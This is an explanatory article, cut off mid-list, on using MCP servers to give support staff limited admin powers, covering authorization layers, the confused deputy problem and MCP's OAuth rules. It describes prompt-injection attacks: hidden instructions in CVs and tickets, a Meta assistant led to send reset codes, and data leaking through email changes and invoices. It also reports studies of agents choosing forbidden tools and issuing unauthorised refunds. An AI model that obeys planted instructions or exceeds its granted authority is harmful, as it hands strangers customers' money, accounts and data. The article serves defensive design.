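# Model Context Protocol servers as limited admin tools for support and operations staff

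## How an assistant gives support staff a few administrative powers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI assistants use other software. An organisation that wants an assistant to act in one of its systems writes an MCP server, a program that offers assistants a list of tools and runs the ones they call. Each tool is one named action with defined inputs, such as issuing a refund. Some companies use a limited admin server, which gives customer-support and operations staff only a small, fixed set of administrative actions. An employee types a request in ordinary language, the assistant's language model selects a tool, and the server carries out the action. The employee never accesses the database directly and doesn't have to wait for an engineer.

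### Panels, consoles and engineers

Support staff often have to change a customer's record, for example to update an email address or correct a duplicate payment. They have usually done this through an internal admin panel, a set of private web pages with forms and buttons. When the panel had no button for the change, an engineer could run a query on the database.

GitLab, which sells software for developers, describes its own version of this arrangement in its staff handbook. According to GitLab's *Handling Internal Requests*, support staff with an administrator account make some changes themselves. For example, they raise a customer's storage limit on the project's settings page and reverse the change on a set date. Requests that the ordinary interfaces cannot handle go to an engineer with console access, meaning a command line that acts directly on the live application. Unlike read-only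 requests, those that modify data need an expert's review and, if a customer asked for the change, proof that the customer owns the account. An engineer should respond within one business day. GitLab's *Rails console* documentation warns that in many cases there are "no handrails" to stop a console user from destroying production data.

Levelbrook, a consultancy, describes a rougher version at an unnamed client with about 20 support staff. As a last resort, an engineer there shared a console session over a video call. First-line staff handled 80% of tickets but could only read records, so they had to escalate every edit, which interrupted an engineer for 5 to 15 minutes. The client did have an admin panel, which covered the predictable 60% of cases. It had no form for the rest, such as a contract that the wrong entity had signed, where three other records also had to be moved. Levelbrook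 rejected letting staff write database queries themselves, because the changes would be hard to audit and staff would need to know how the tables link together. It also rejected giving the model direct database access, because one wrong condition in a command could wipe out a customer's data. Levelbrook is describing its own work, and outsiders cannot check the percentages, but the division of labour is close to GitLab's.

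Panels also cost money to build and maintain. In *How Plural Uses MCP*, Smallberg writes that each new panel at his infrastructure-software company needs pages, back-end code, a login, and upkeep for as long as anyone uses it. Respondents to Retool's survey *The 2022 State of Internal Tools* (2022) spent 33% of their time on internal tools. Retool sells software for building such panels, and many respondents were its customers, so the typical share is probably lower.

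An assistant appeals to companies for two reasons. It can handle a request that no form anticipated by combining several small actions, so nobody has to design a page for each kind of request. It can also read from several systems. Plain's *What is MCP?*, a guide from a support-software vendor, describes staff who check a ticketing system, a customer database, a bug tracker and a knowledge base to answer one question. These are all sellers' arguments, and they leave out some of the work. Somebody still has to write each tool and decide what it refuses, and Smallberg concedes that this back-end logic needs careful design.

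### A short history of the protocol

Assistants could call outside software before MCP, but each pairing of an assistant with a system needed its own connector. Plain calculates that five AI tools and ten work applications would need 50 connectors, whereas with a shared protocol each of the 15 products implements it once. The AI company Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 to replace these separate connectors, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. The existing maintainers kept control of the technical direction, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2025), which also reported 97 million monthly downloads of the code libraries for building clients and servers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted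 more than 10,000 published servers at the time. By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Download and server counts don't measure how many companies have put administrative powers behind a server.

The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol blog listed no later one in late November. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change is that each request is now self-contained. Earlier versions began with a handshake and kept a session open between client and server. The revision also tightened the authorization rules.

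### The path of one request

The example in this section is an invented company that sells subscriptions, employs 40 support staff and runs one limited admin server with six tools.

| Tool | What the call contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find customer | Name, email address or customer number | The server returns the account record |
| Read ticket | Ticket number | The server returns the customer's messages |
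| Resend invoice | Invoice number | The server emails the invoice to the address on the account |
| Refund up to 50 euros | Customer number, payment, amount | Money goes back to the customer |
| Change email address | Customer number, new address | The new address replaces the old one on the account |
| Suspend account | Customer number, reason | The customer loses access |

In the specification's terms, the assistant on the employee's screen is the host. It holds the conversation and creates an MCP client for each server it connects to, which sends the calls to that server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. This protects privacy but leaves the server with less information for checking a request. When a refund call arrives, the server has a customer number,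 a payment and an amount, but not the complaint that led to the refund. It can therefore enforce a limit, but it has little basis for judging whether the refund makes sense.

The client first asks the server for its list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the format of the reply, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema (a machine-readable definition of the inputs the tool accepts). The list may vary with the caller's permissions, so a trainee's assistant might never receive the "suspend account" tool. The host then combines the tools from every connected server into a single registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol documentation describes.

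An employee types that Ms Novak paid 30 euros twice in March and should get one payment back. The model can't connect to the server directly, so it produces structured text that names a tool and fills in the inputs, here "find customer" with the name Novak. The host passes this to the client, which sends it to the server. The server looks up the account and returns the record, usually as text. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses the whole conversation to produce the next call, a refund of 30 euros on the second payment. The server runs that call and returns a confirmation, which the model turns into a sentence for the employee.

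An assistant can require a person to approve a call after the model chooses it and before the server acts. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that applications ask for confirmation on sensitive operations. These recommendations are for whoever builds the assistant, and Plain advises support teams to check how their own tool handles approval. A server can also pause partway through a call by returning a message that more input is required. The client then repeats the call with the employee's answer attached. The company could use this for suspensions in any assistant that supports the feature.

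Refusals follow the same path. If the employee requests a refund of 80 euros, the server should return an error stating that the limit is 50. The specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but with a spending limit, the error also gives the model the limit, and it may then request 50.

Each request stands alone, so the server cannot assume that a refund call follows a legitimate lookup. If a server needs to link calls, it gives the model an identifier to include in later ones. Under the specification's guidance, this identifier is only a name, and the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call. The server should do the same with a customer number, because including one in a call proves only that the model got it from somewhere.

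### Whose permission the server uses

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what they may do. At the subscription company, employees sign in through an identity provider, the system that also records their groups and roles. A role is a set of permissions attached to a job. For example, first-line support might have every tool except "suspend account", which only team leads can use. The client obtains an access token, a credential valid for a limited time, through the protocol's sign-in procedure and sends it with each request. The token carries scopes, labels that each name a class of permitted actions, such as issuing refunds. Scopes limit what the assistant may do on the employee's behalf, so it may be unable to suspend an account even when the employee's role allows it.

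To move money, the refund tool has to log in to the company's payment system, and it may well use a service credential, the server's own login, which can refund any amount to any customer. In that case, only the server's code enforces the 50-euro limit. Plural's MCP servers reach the database through the connections that the main application already uses, but they identify each employee by a separate token, which expires after 15 minutes. The token carries the employee's email address and group memberships, which the server uses to decide what that employee may do. With a shared login like this, the database cannot tell one employee from another, so if a programmer forgets the permission check in one tool, everyone who can call that tool can do anything through it that the server's login allows.

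Alternatively, the server can act with the employee's own permissions in the back-end system, which then blocks anything the employee could not do by hand. This is safer where possible. But many support staff have no account in the payment system or the database, and avoiding the need to give them one is a large part of the reason for building the server.

### Instructions hidden in a ticket

Both kinds of identity check assume that the request comes from the employee, but a language model may be acting on someone else's instructions. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate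 for interview. He argues that the weakness lies in how these models work. Programmers largely stopped SQL injection by keeping commands apart from data, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the employee's request and a stranger's message. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate power that is led to use it for someone who lacks that power, and recommends that designers assume an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. At the subscription company, anyone who can write to support can use the "read ticket" tool to get text into the same conversation in which the assistant issues refunds and suspensions.

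Such an attack passes every check in the previous section, because the employee has signed in, the token is genuine, and the role includes refunds. Guidance from the US signals-intelligence agency, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), treats authentication, authorization and input validation as necessary with MCP but inadequate against the new risks. It is harder to establish how often prompt injection succeeds against support assistants. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports on a review by OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, but 28 of the 53 projects OWASP tracked were coding agents, which read different material and hold different powers.

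### The walled garden and its alternatives

In a walled garden, staff and their assistants can reach only the tools the organisation has approved. The six-tool server can't enforce this alone, because the host gives the model the tools of every server it connects to. If an employee adds a second server, such as one for personal email, the model could send out what "find customer" returned. The company therefore has to control which servers the assistant may use as well as what its own server offers.

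Whether the result is safe depends on what access the 40 staff would otherwise have. The server is an obvious improvement on raw database access, because a bad refund call costs at most 50 euros, while a bad database command can damage every account. Levelbrook's claim that its permissions were strict enough for an intern applies to this case, because its client started from a shared console. If staff would otherwise have to ask an engineer for every change, the server gives 40 people four new powers and removes the engineer who might have noticed an odd request. Plain's advice to start with read-only tools and add the others one at a time suits a company in that position.

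An admin panel is the strongest alternative to the assistant. It can offer the same six actions with the same limit, using the same service credential, and attackers have broken into panels too. On a panel, the employee reads the ticket and chooses the action and the amount. With the assistant, a model that has read the ticket proposes both, and the employee may or may not check them before the action runs. A company whose panel already works has to decide whether the convenience of asking in plain language is worth that change.

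## Why limited powers can add up to broad ones

The subscription company's server offers only six tools and refuses any refund above 50 euros. But an attacker can make several calls and take other steps outside the server, so limits on single calls do not determine how much damage is possible. Computer scientists studied this problem on shared computers long before language models existed, and two of their texts describe arrangements much like this one.

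### Least privilege and related principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protecting data on a shared computer. It also defines a "protected subsystem", which is close to a limited admin server. Only certain programs can access the data, and everyone else has to call those programs at designated entry points. The six tools are entry points of this kind to the customer database and the payment system.

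Under the principle of least privilege, each program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. At the subscription company, the principle applies to the server as well as the staff. The refund tool needs a payment-system login that can issue refunds. If the same login can also send money to new bank accounts, an attacker who exploits a bug in the server can do that too, even though no tool needs that permission.

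Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, so the server has to check each call even after deciding which tools to show the employee. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. Plural accepts a small version of this risk, since someone who loses a role could keep its powers until their 15-minute token expires.

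A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless some rule permits it. A bug in a permitting rule usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a bug in a forbidding rule lets someone in, and perhaps nobody notices. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a bug of the second kind in an early version of the paper's own payment checker, which refused amounts above a ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed because it is neither above nor below any number. The repaired version permits an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

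### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

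Hardy concluded that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using. He considered having the compiler check file names but found that every version failed. Users had good reasons to write to other directories, and some had legitimate access to the system directory. A ban on the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

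The refund tool is in the same position as the compiler. The payment system receives the server's login, which is allowed to refund anyone, and the customer number in the call, like the file name, was chosen by someone else. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as a case where the user has no right to a resource, but the agent does and uses it at the user's request. In its example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the assistant fetches the figures with its own login.

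Checking the employee's permissions fixes that case. It doesn't help when a ticket contains the instruction, because the employee is allowed to issue refunds and the formal condition is not met. The person without authority is the stranger who wrote the ticket, and the server receives no information about that person's involvement. The model is then a second confused deputy in front of the first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies this as a difference from the older problem. Hardy's compiler received a file name from a known user in an explicit request, whereas a model can pick up a hostile request from a document it was asked to read.

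### What one call can do

Effective authority is the set of calls that will actually succeed. A call here means a tool together with its inputs, so refunding 30 euros to Ms Novak and refunding her 80 euros are different calls. Four sets determine the result:

- U, the calls that the employee's role permits
- S, the calls that the token's scopes cover
- T, the calls that the offered tools accept, including limits in their code
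- B, the calls that the back-end systems will carry out for whichever login the server uses

If every layer checks, a call has to belong to all four sets:

effective authority = U ∩ S ∩ T ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means "the part in common". Adding a layer can only shrink the result, and a mistake in one layer does no harm if another layer refuses the call.

Now suppose that the server uses one service credential and never checks the employee. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers of this kind, which run later calls under a shared authorisation whoever triggered them. The employee's permissions drop out:

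effective authority = S ∩ T ∩ B

B is also much larger than it would be under an employee's own login, because the service credential can refund any customer's payment, up to the amount paid. If the server also ignores the scopes, the tools' own code is almost the only remaining limit.

The table shows five calls by a first-line employee, who may use every tool except "suspend account". The token's scopes cover all six tools, and the server uses the service credential in both cases.

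| Call | Role | Scopes | Tools | Back end | If every layer checks | If nobody checks the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a 30-euro duplicate payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Refund 80 euros | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Refund 40 euros on a 30-euro payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fails | Fails |
| Suspend an account | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails | Succeeds |
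| Delete an account | No | No | No | Yes | Fails | Fails |

The two set-ups differ only in the fourth row. First-line staff doing their normal work would never notice the missing check, nor would a tester who tried only permitted requests. To find it, someone has to sign in as a first-line employee and attempt a suspension. Leaving the tool off that employee's list does not replace the check, because a client could still call the tool by name.

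The formula covers one call. A server that checks each call separately permits every sequence of permitted calls, including sequences the company would never approve as a whole. *Sapien* (2026) defines a policy as a rule over the whole sequence of calls and results. In its example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. Nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the agent has read the transaction list, so a list of permitted tools has to allow payments to anyone, and limits fixed in advance can't name the recipient. A rule that uses earlier results can require the recipient and the amount to appear in the transaction list. The 50-euro limit has the same gap, because it permits a refund to a customer who never complained.

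### An email change followed by a password reset

On most websites, whoever controls the email address on an account can reset its password, so changing the address can give someone else control of the account. An attacker who wants Ms Novak's account could write to support, pretending to be her, and say that she has lost access to her old mailbox. If the employee or the assistant changes the address, the attacker can click "forgot password" on the company's public login page, receive the link at the new address and sign in.

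The server handled one valid call, and the reset happened on the website, which nobody thought of as part of the admin server. Reviewing the six tools alone would not reveal the takeover, because the power of the email tool depends on how the rest of the company uses email addresses.

Something similar happened at Meta in 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker told Meta's AI support assistant to link an Instagram account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a password reset code. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) attributes the problem to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The two reports differ on the mechanism, but in both, a reset message reached an address the owner did not control. According to Meta, the attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication,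 a second proof of identity at login.

The subscription company could require confirmation from the old address before making the change, or block password resets for a few days afterward. Both would hinder the attacker, but they would also hinder the customer who really has lost a mailbox, who is the main reason for having the tool. Another option is for a second employee to verify the customer's identity by some route other than the ticket. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, which requires two independent keys for one lock.

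### Two hundred small refunds

Limiting the size of each refund does not limit the total. With a cap of 50 euros per refund, 200 refunds can come to 10,000 euros, and every call passes. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this a cumulative sum violation. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars at a time and 250 dollars a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each allowed on its own, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit. Kurady and several co-authors work for an AI governance company, but their argument is arithmetic that readers can check.

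Other features of the payment system narrow the risk. Refunds go back to the customer who paid, and the system won't return more than that customer spent, so the 200 refunds require at least 10,000 euros of real payments. A stranger gains little from refunding other people, but a long-standing customer, or a dishonest employee with their own account, could recover a year's fees in instalments. Even without an attacker, an assistant working through a backlog could misread a complaint about late delivery as a refund request and repeat the error on every similar ticket. It could also split an 80-euro refund that the server has just rejected into refunds of 50 and 30 euros.

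The fix is to add a check on the running total. Kurady and colleagues stress that moving an existing check would not help, because none of them tracks the total. Since each MCP request is independent, the server has to store the total in its own database. It also has to update the total and issue the refund as one step, or two simultaneous calls could both refund the last 50 euros available.

The company must then decide whose total to limit. A daily limit of 500 euros per employee still allows 40 employees to refund 20,000 euros a day, and it works only if the server can identify which employee is making each call. A customer with several accounts can exceed a per-customer limit, a weakness that Kurady and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. The company probably needs more than one of these limits, plus one for the whole server.

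Information from reading tools adds up in the same way. If "find customer" returns one record per call, 5,000 calls can copy 5,000 records. Surapani and colleagues add that an assistant may also infer things that no single source disclosed, for example by combining records, tickets and messages. How much someone learns is harder to cap than money because no number measures it.

### The lethal trifecta

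Sometimes the danger comes from the combination of tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) warned against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Together, these let an attacker plant an instruction in the text, which the assistant may follow by fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker.

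The subscription company has the first two ingredients in "find customer" and "read ticket". Two permitted calls together can supply the third, although no single tool sends a message to an address of the caller's choosing. "Change email address" can put an attacker's address on Ms Novak's account, and "resend invoice" then sends her invoice there. The address itself can also carry data. If the company sends a confirmation to every new address, an attacker who is also a customer could write a ticket telling the assistant to change the attacker's own address to one that contains Ms Novak's phone number, at a domain the attacker owns. The confirmation email would then deliver the number. Even without these tricks, an assistant that drafts support staff's routine replies to customers could include something from another customer's record.

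Adding servers makes it easier to find a way to send data out. Willison's main complaint is that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and he notes that loading an image from a web address can be enough to leak data. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a chain in which an agent reads sensitive data, compresses it to disguise it and sends it through a general network tool, with valid permission at every step. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 public servers (27.2%) had tools that could be used in data-leak chains.

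The trifecta describes data theft, so it leaves out an attacker who wants a refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by expanding the third ingredient to include changing anything in a system. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three ingredients in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. An assistant using the six-tool server has all three as soon as it opens a ticket. The company could require approval for refunds, email changes and suspensions. It could also remove "read ticket" and have employees read tickets themselves. "Find customer" would still return some text written by strangers, because customers enter their own names and addresses. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly.

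Newer models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports a test from July 2026 in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding assistant, with its automatic screening of actions switched on. Willison still prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from the assistant, because he can think of attacks that the screening might miss, such as an instruction to run a malicious software package. The test covered coding, where the hostile text and the available actions differ from those in support. The choice of model also matters, and a busy support desk has an obvious reason to choose a cheap one. Across 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic reports that cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of attacks on average, against 19% for the leading ones.

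### Whether a short list of tools is safe

The limited server is still useful. Someone who can send a database raw SQL, its command language, can delete a whole table. Nobody can do that through the six tools, however they word a ticket, because none of the tools deletes tables. This protection is the strongest argument for a fixed list of tools. It depends on the tools' code being sound, but not on the model's judgement.

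Removing a tool also works far better than telling a model not to use it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks in which the tool that best fitted the request was forbidden. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48% to 68.5% of cases. With written instructions naming the permitted tools, they still did so in up to 37%. When a proxy hid the forbidden tools, the rate was necessarily zero, but this result does not show how the models used the remaining tools.

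A short list is also easier to review. Six tools give 36 ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself, and a team could go through them in an afternoon. The team would find the repeated refund and the email change followed by the invoice, but it would miss the password reset, which isn't on any list. Sixty tools give 3,600 pairs, which is too many to review by hand.

The number of tools is a poor measure of power. A server whose only tool is "run query" still gives access to the database. Surapani and colleagues criticise designs that only cut the list of tools, because each remaining tool keeps its full power. Mellafe Zuvic found the same gap in the public code of three popular kits for building AI agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to expose, but by default none checks whether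 the amount or recipient in a call is authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a scripted model output containing an instruction to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the software checked only that the output had the right format.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with an operator who asked to refund a customer 1,200 dollars at once. The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the request to someone senior. When the refund tool had no limit, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Restricting which specialist agents were available added no check on the amount. In nine other trials, the refund stayed within a per-call limit but was still wrong because the request should have gone to a person first. A company that relies on a short list therefore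 has to write limits on amounts, recipients and totals into the tools themselves.

### Roles and capabilities

Permissions can attach to a job, through a role, or to a particular object. Roles are easy to manage because the identity provider already records who works in first-line support, and a manager can quickly see who may suspend accounts. A role check would have corrected the fourth row of the table. But a role that allows refunds allows them for every customer. Surapani and colleagues use nearly the same example. They say the permissions of a "support assistant" should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data, none of which the role takes into account.

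A capability is an unforgeable right to one object. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Hardy proposed solving the compiler problem with capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it, so nobody would need rules about file names. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle, so he had a product to promote, but his solution does remove the cause of the accident.

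At the subscription company, opening Ms Novak's ticket could create a capability for one refund of up to 30 euros on her second March payment. The refund tool would accept this capability in place of a customer number. Mentioning Ms Novak in another customer's ticket would not create it. Ordinary software or the employee would have to create the capability, because a model that could issue its own capabilities could be manipulated into issuing the wrong ones. If the capability passes through the model as text, the model might repeat it elsewhere, so the server should check that it comes from the employee who received it.

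A capability can also expire when the job is done. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this on coding agents with a system that withdraws access to a file once the relevant subtask ends. The system blocked all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while an otherwise matching system that didn't withdraw access allowed all ten. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds restrictions on where an agent may send data and whether it may pass its authority to another agent.

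Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the two, with roles for broad entitlements and capabilities for authority that one party hands to another. They found no agent framework that applies the capability approach from end to end, so a company would have to build much of it. It could reasonably start with the refund tool, since the payment and the amount are usually clear from the ticket. Capabilities would help less with the email tool, because if an impostor claims to be Ms Novak and the company believes the claim, the system will issue a valid capability for her account.

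## What the protocol requires and what it leaves to the server

The protocol's authorization rules mostly concern the access token. They cover how a client obtains one, which server may accept it, and what happens when its scopes are too narrow. The company has to define most of the other layers that determine whether a call succeeds.

The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July. Like most internet standards, it uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for advice that a developer may set aside with good reason, and MAY for an option. A company can rely on even a MUST only if the software follows the specification. If a programmer forgets a required check, the server will still run and assistants will still connect to it.

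Authorization is optional. A server that uses it and accepts connections over the web should follow these rules. A server that runs on the user's own computer should instead read its credentials from that computer's settings. The subscription company is better off with one central server that requires a token, because with local servers, 40 laptops would each need a credential for the payment system.

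### From reading a ticket to issuing a refund

The rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. An authorization server signs the user in and issues the tokens. The company's identity provider or a separate program could do this job. Suppose the company has defined one scope for reading tickets and another for issuing refunds. A first-line employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket.

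1. The client sends the call without a token. The server refuses with status code 401, the web's standard reply for a missing or invalid login. The reply should name the scope that the call needs, which is ticket reading, and it points to a document about the server.
2. The client reads that document to find the authorization server, then fetches the authorization server's own description of its sign-in addresses and features.
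3. The client opens a browser window, where the employee signs in and agrees that the assistant may read tickets. The client's request also names the MCP server it wants to call.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client repeats the call with the token attached.

Someone who intercepts the one-time code could try to exchange it for a token before the client does. To prevent this, the client creates a secret before it opens the browser and initially sends only a scrambled version. The authorization server issues a token only to a client that can produce the original. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server does not support this method.

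The July revision also addresses an attack on clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of them could trick the client into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must now check the issuer's name whenever the reply includes it. Authorization servers are advised but not required to include the name, though a later revision is expected to require it, according to Model Context Protocol. For now, the check doesn't protect clients when a server omits the name, which matters most to companies whose staff connect to many outside servers.

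In the afternoon, the employee asks the assistant to refund Ms Novak's duplicate payment. The token only covers reading tickets, so the server should reply with status code 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the refund scope. The client then asks the authorization server for a token that covers the refund scope as well as the scopes it already had, which is called step-up authorization. It then retries the refund, and after a few failures it should treat the refusal as permanent.

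With step-up, the assistant holds no token that can move money until someone needs a refund, so a thief who steals an earlier token can't issue refunds with it. The extra consent page might also expose a prompt injection, because an employee who asked only for a summary and then sees a request to allow refunds has a reason to look at the ticket again. But the new token covers every refund until it expires, so a hidden instruction in the next ticket would not trigger another consent page.

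The consent page is also a poor substitute for a role check. If the company's authorization server requires only the employee's consent, a trainee whose role excludes refunds can consent and receive the refund scope. The specification does not cover how an authorization server makes its decisions, so the company has to make that server check the role before it issues the token, or make the MCP server check it on each call. Doing both protects against a mistake in either.

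MCP's step-up authorization checks only whether the client may perform an action, not whether the employee is still at the keyboard. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, contrasts it with a similarly named internet standard that lets a server demand a fresh sign-in. If a team lead leaves a laptop unlocked, a passer-by could suspend an account with a token that already covers suspensions. The company would have to add the fresh sign-in itself.

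Support for step-up may also be patchy. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how developers at the company, which sells software for connecting applications, gave each tool its own scope and tested the result with the protocol's official example client. They had assumed that step-up was a solved problem and found that it wasn't yet. A company that plans to rely on step-up should test a refund with the assistant its staff will use.

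### Tokens that work at one server only

Anyone who holds an access token can use it, so the specification limits where it works. When the client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it intends to call. That server is the token's audience, and every MCP server must reject tokens with a different audience.

Suppose the subscription company also lets staff connect the assistant to an outside firm's lunch-ordering server, and the same identity provider issues tokens for both servers. Every employee who orders lunch sends a token to the lunch firm. If the admin server checked only the provider's signature and the employee's name, someone at the lunch firm could copy a token and use it to issue refunds. The token would be genuine, and the company's logs would list the refunds under that employee's name. An audience check prevents this because the admin server rejects tokens issued for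 the lunch server.

According to Model Context Protocol, the binding works only when the authorization server supports it. The client must name the MCP server either way, but an authorization server that ignores the name may issue a token with no audience. The MCP server must then verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token. It is simpler to choose an authorization server that supports the binding.

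The specification also forbids an MCP server to pass the client's token on to another system. A server that forwarded the token to issue refunds would not need a separate credential for the payment system, but the payment system would have to accept the client's token. The client could then send refund requests there directly and avoid the 50-euro limit, which exists only in the MCP server's code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that clients could bypass rate limits and monitoring in the same way. It adds that the payment system's logs could show the wrong source for a forwarded request, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

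The MCP server has to use a separate token issued by the payment system's own authorization server, which keeps the employee's token out of the payment system. This rule doesn't limit what the server's own credential can do there. A server whose credential can refund any customer still complies, even if it doesn't check who is making the request.

An audience check also does not stop an attacker from using a stolen token at the server it was issued for. The main protection against this is a short token lifetime, which the specification recommends without giving a number of minutes. The specification sets a stricter rule for refresh tokens, the longer-lasting credentials that a client uses to get new access tokens. If a client cannot keep a secret, as with most programs on an employee's laptop, the authorization server must replace the refresh token after each use.

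### How a remembered consent can admit a stranger

Some MCP servers are proxies, which connect assistants to another company's service with its own sign-in. Suppose the payment provider gives each team lead an account, and the company's MCP server connects to the provider as an application with one fixed ID, whichever assistant is calling. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on this arrangement.

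1. A team lead connects the approved assistant. The payment provider asks whether the company's MCP server may use her account, she agrees, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the team lead a link that starts a sign-in for the new client, and she clicks on it.
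4. The provider recognises the MCP server's ID and finds the cookie. It skips the consent page and sends a code to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server creates a code of its own for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges that code for a token.

The attacker can now call the tools as the team lead, although she consented only to the approved assistant. The provider had stored her consent to the MCP server and couldn't detect which client was connecting through it. The secret that protects one-time codes doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the sign-in and has the secret. In Model Context Protocol's terms, this is a confused deputy problem, with the proxy as the deputy.

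The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user for consent itself, separately for each client, before sending them to the provider. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it wants at the provider and show the address that will receive the tokens. The server must record which clients each user has approved and reject a return address that differs in any way from the registered one. If the server sets the cookie that marks a sign-in as approved before the user has agreed, an attacker can construct a link that bypasses the consent page.

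With this remedy, the link in step 3 opens a page that asks the team lead about a client she has never heard of, but she still has to notice that it is unfamiliar. An attacker can give the client a familiar name, in which case the return address may be the only clue. For clients that run on the user's own computer, even the address may not help. *Security Best Practices* describes an attacker who presents the published identity of a legitimate client and receives the code at a local address, so the user sees the legitimate name.

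A company that runs a walled garden is better off registering its clients in advance and refusing all others. The specification also allows a client to identify itself by publishing a description at a web address or by registering itself on the spot. The July revision deprecates self-registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers, but the Model Context Protocol guidance notes that the proxy attack can still occur. The subscription company needs only one assistant. If it accepts only that preregistered assistant, the attacker fails at step 2, and nobody has to judge a consent page.

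### Access through the company's identity provider

In the ordinary flow, each employee consents to each server separately. With 40 staff and five servers, that means 200 consent pages, and when someone leaves, the company has to withdraw their access at each service. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the protocol, moves the decision to the identity provider. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the extension in June 2025, and *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that it was stable.

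Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the steps:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant with a company account, and the client keeps the resulting proof of identity.
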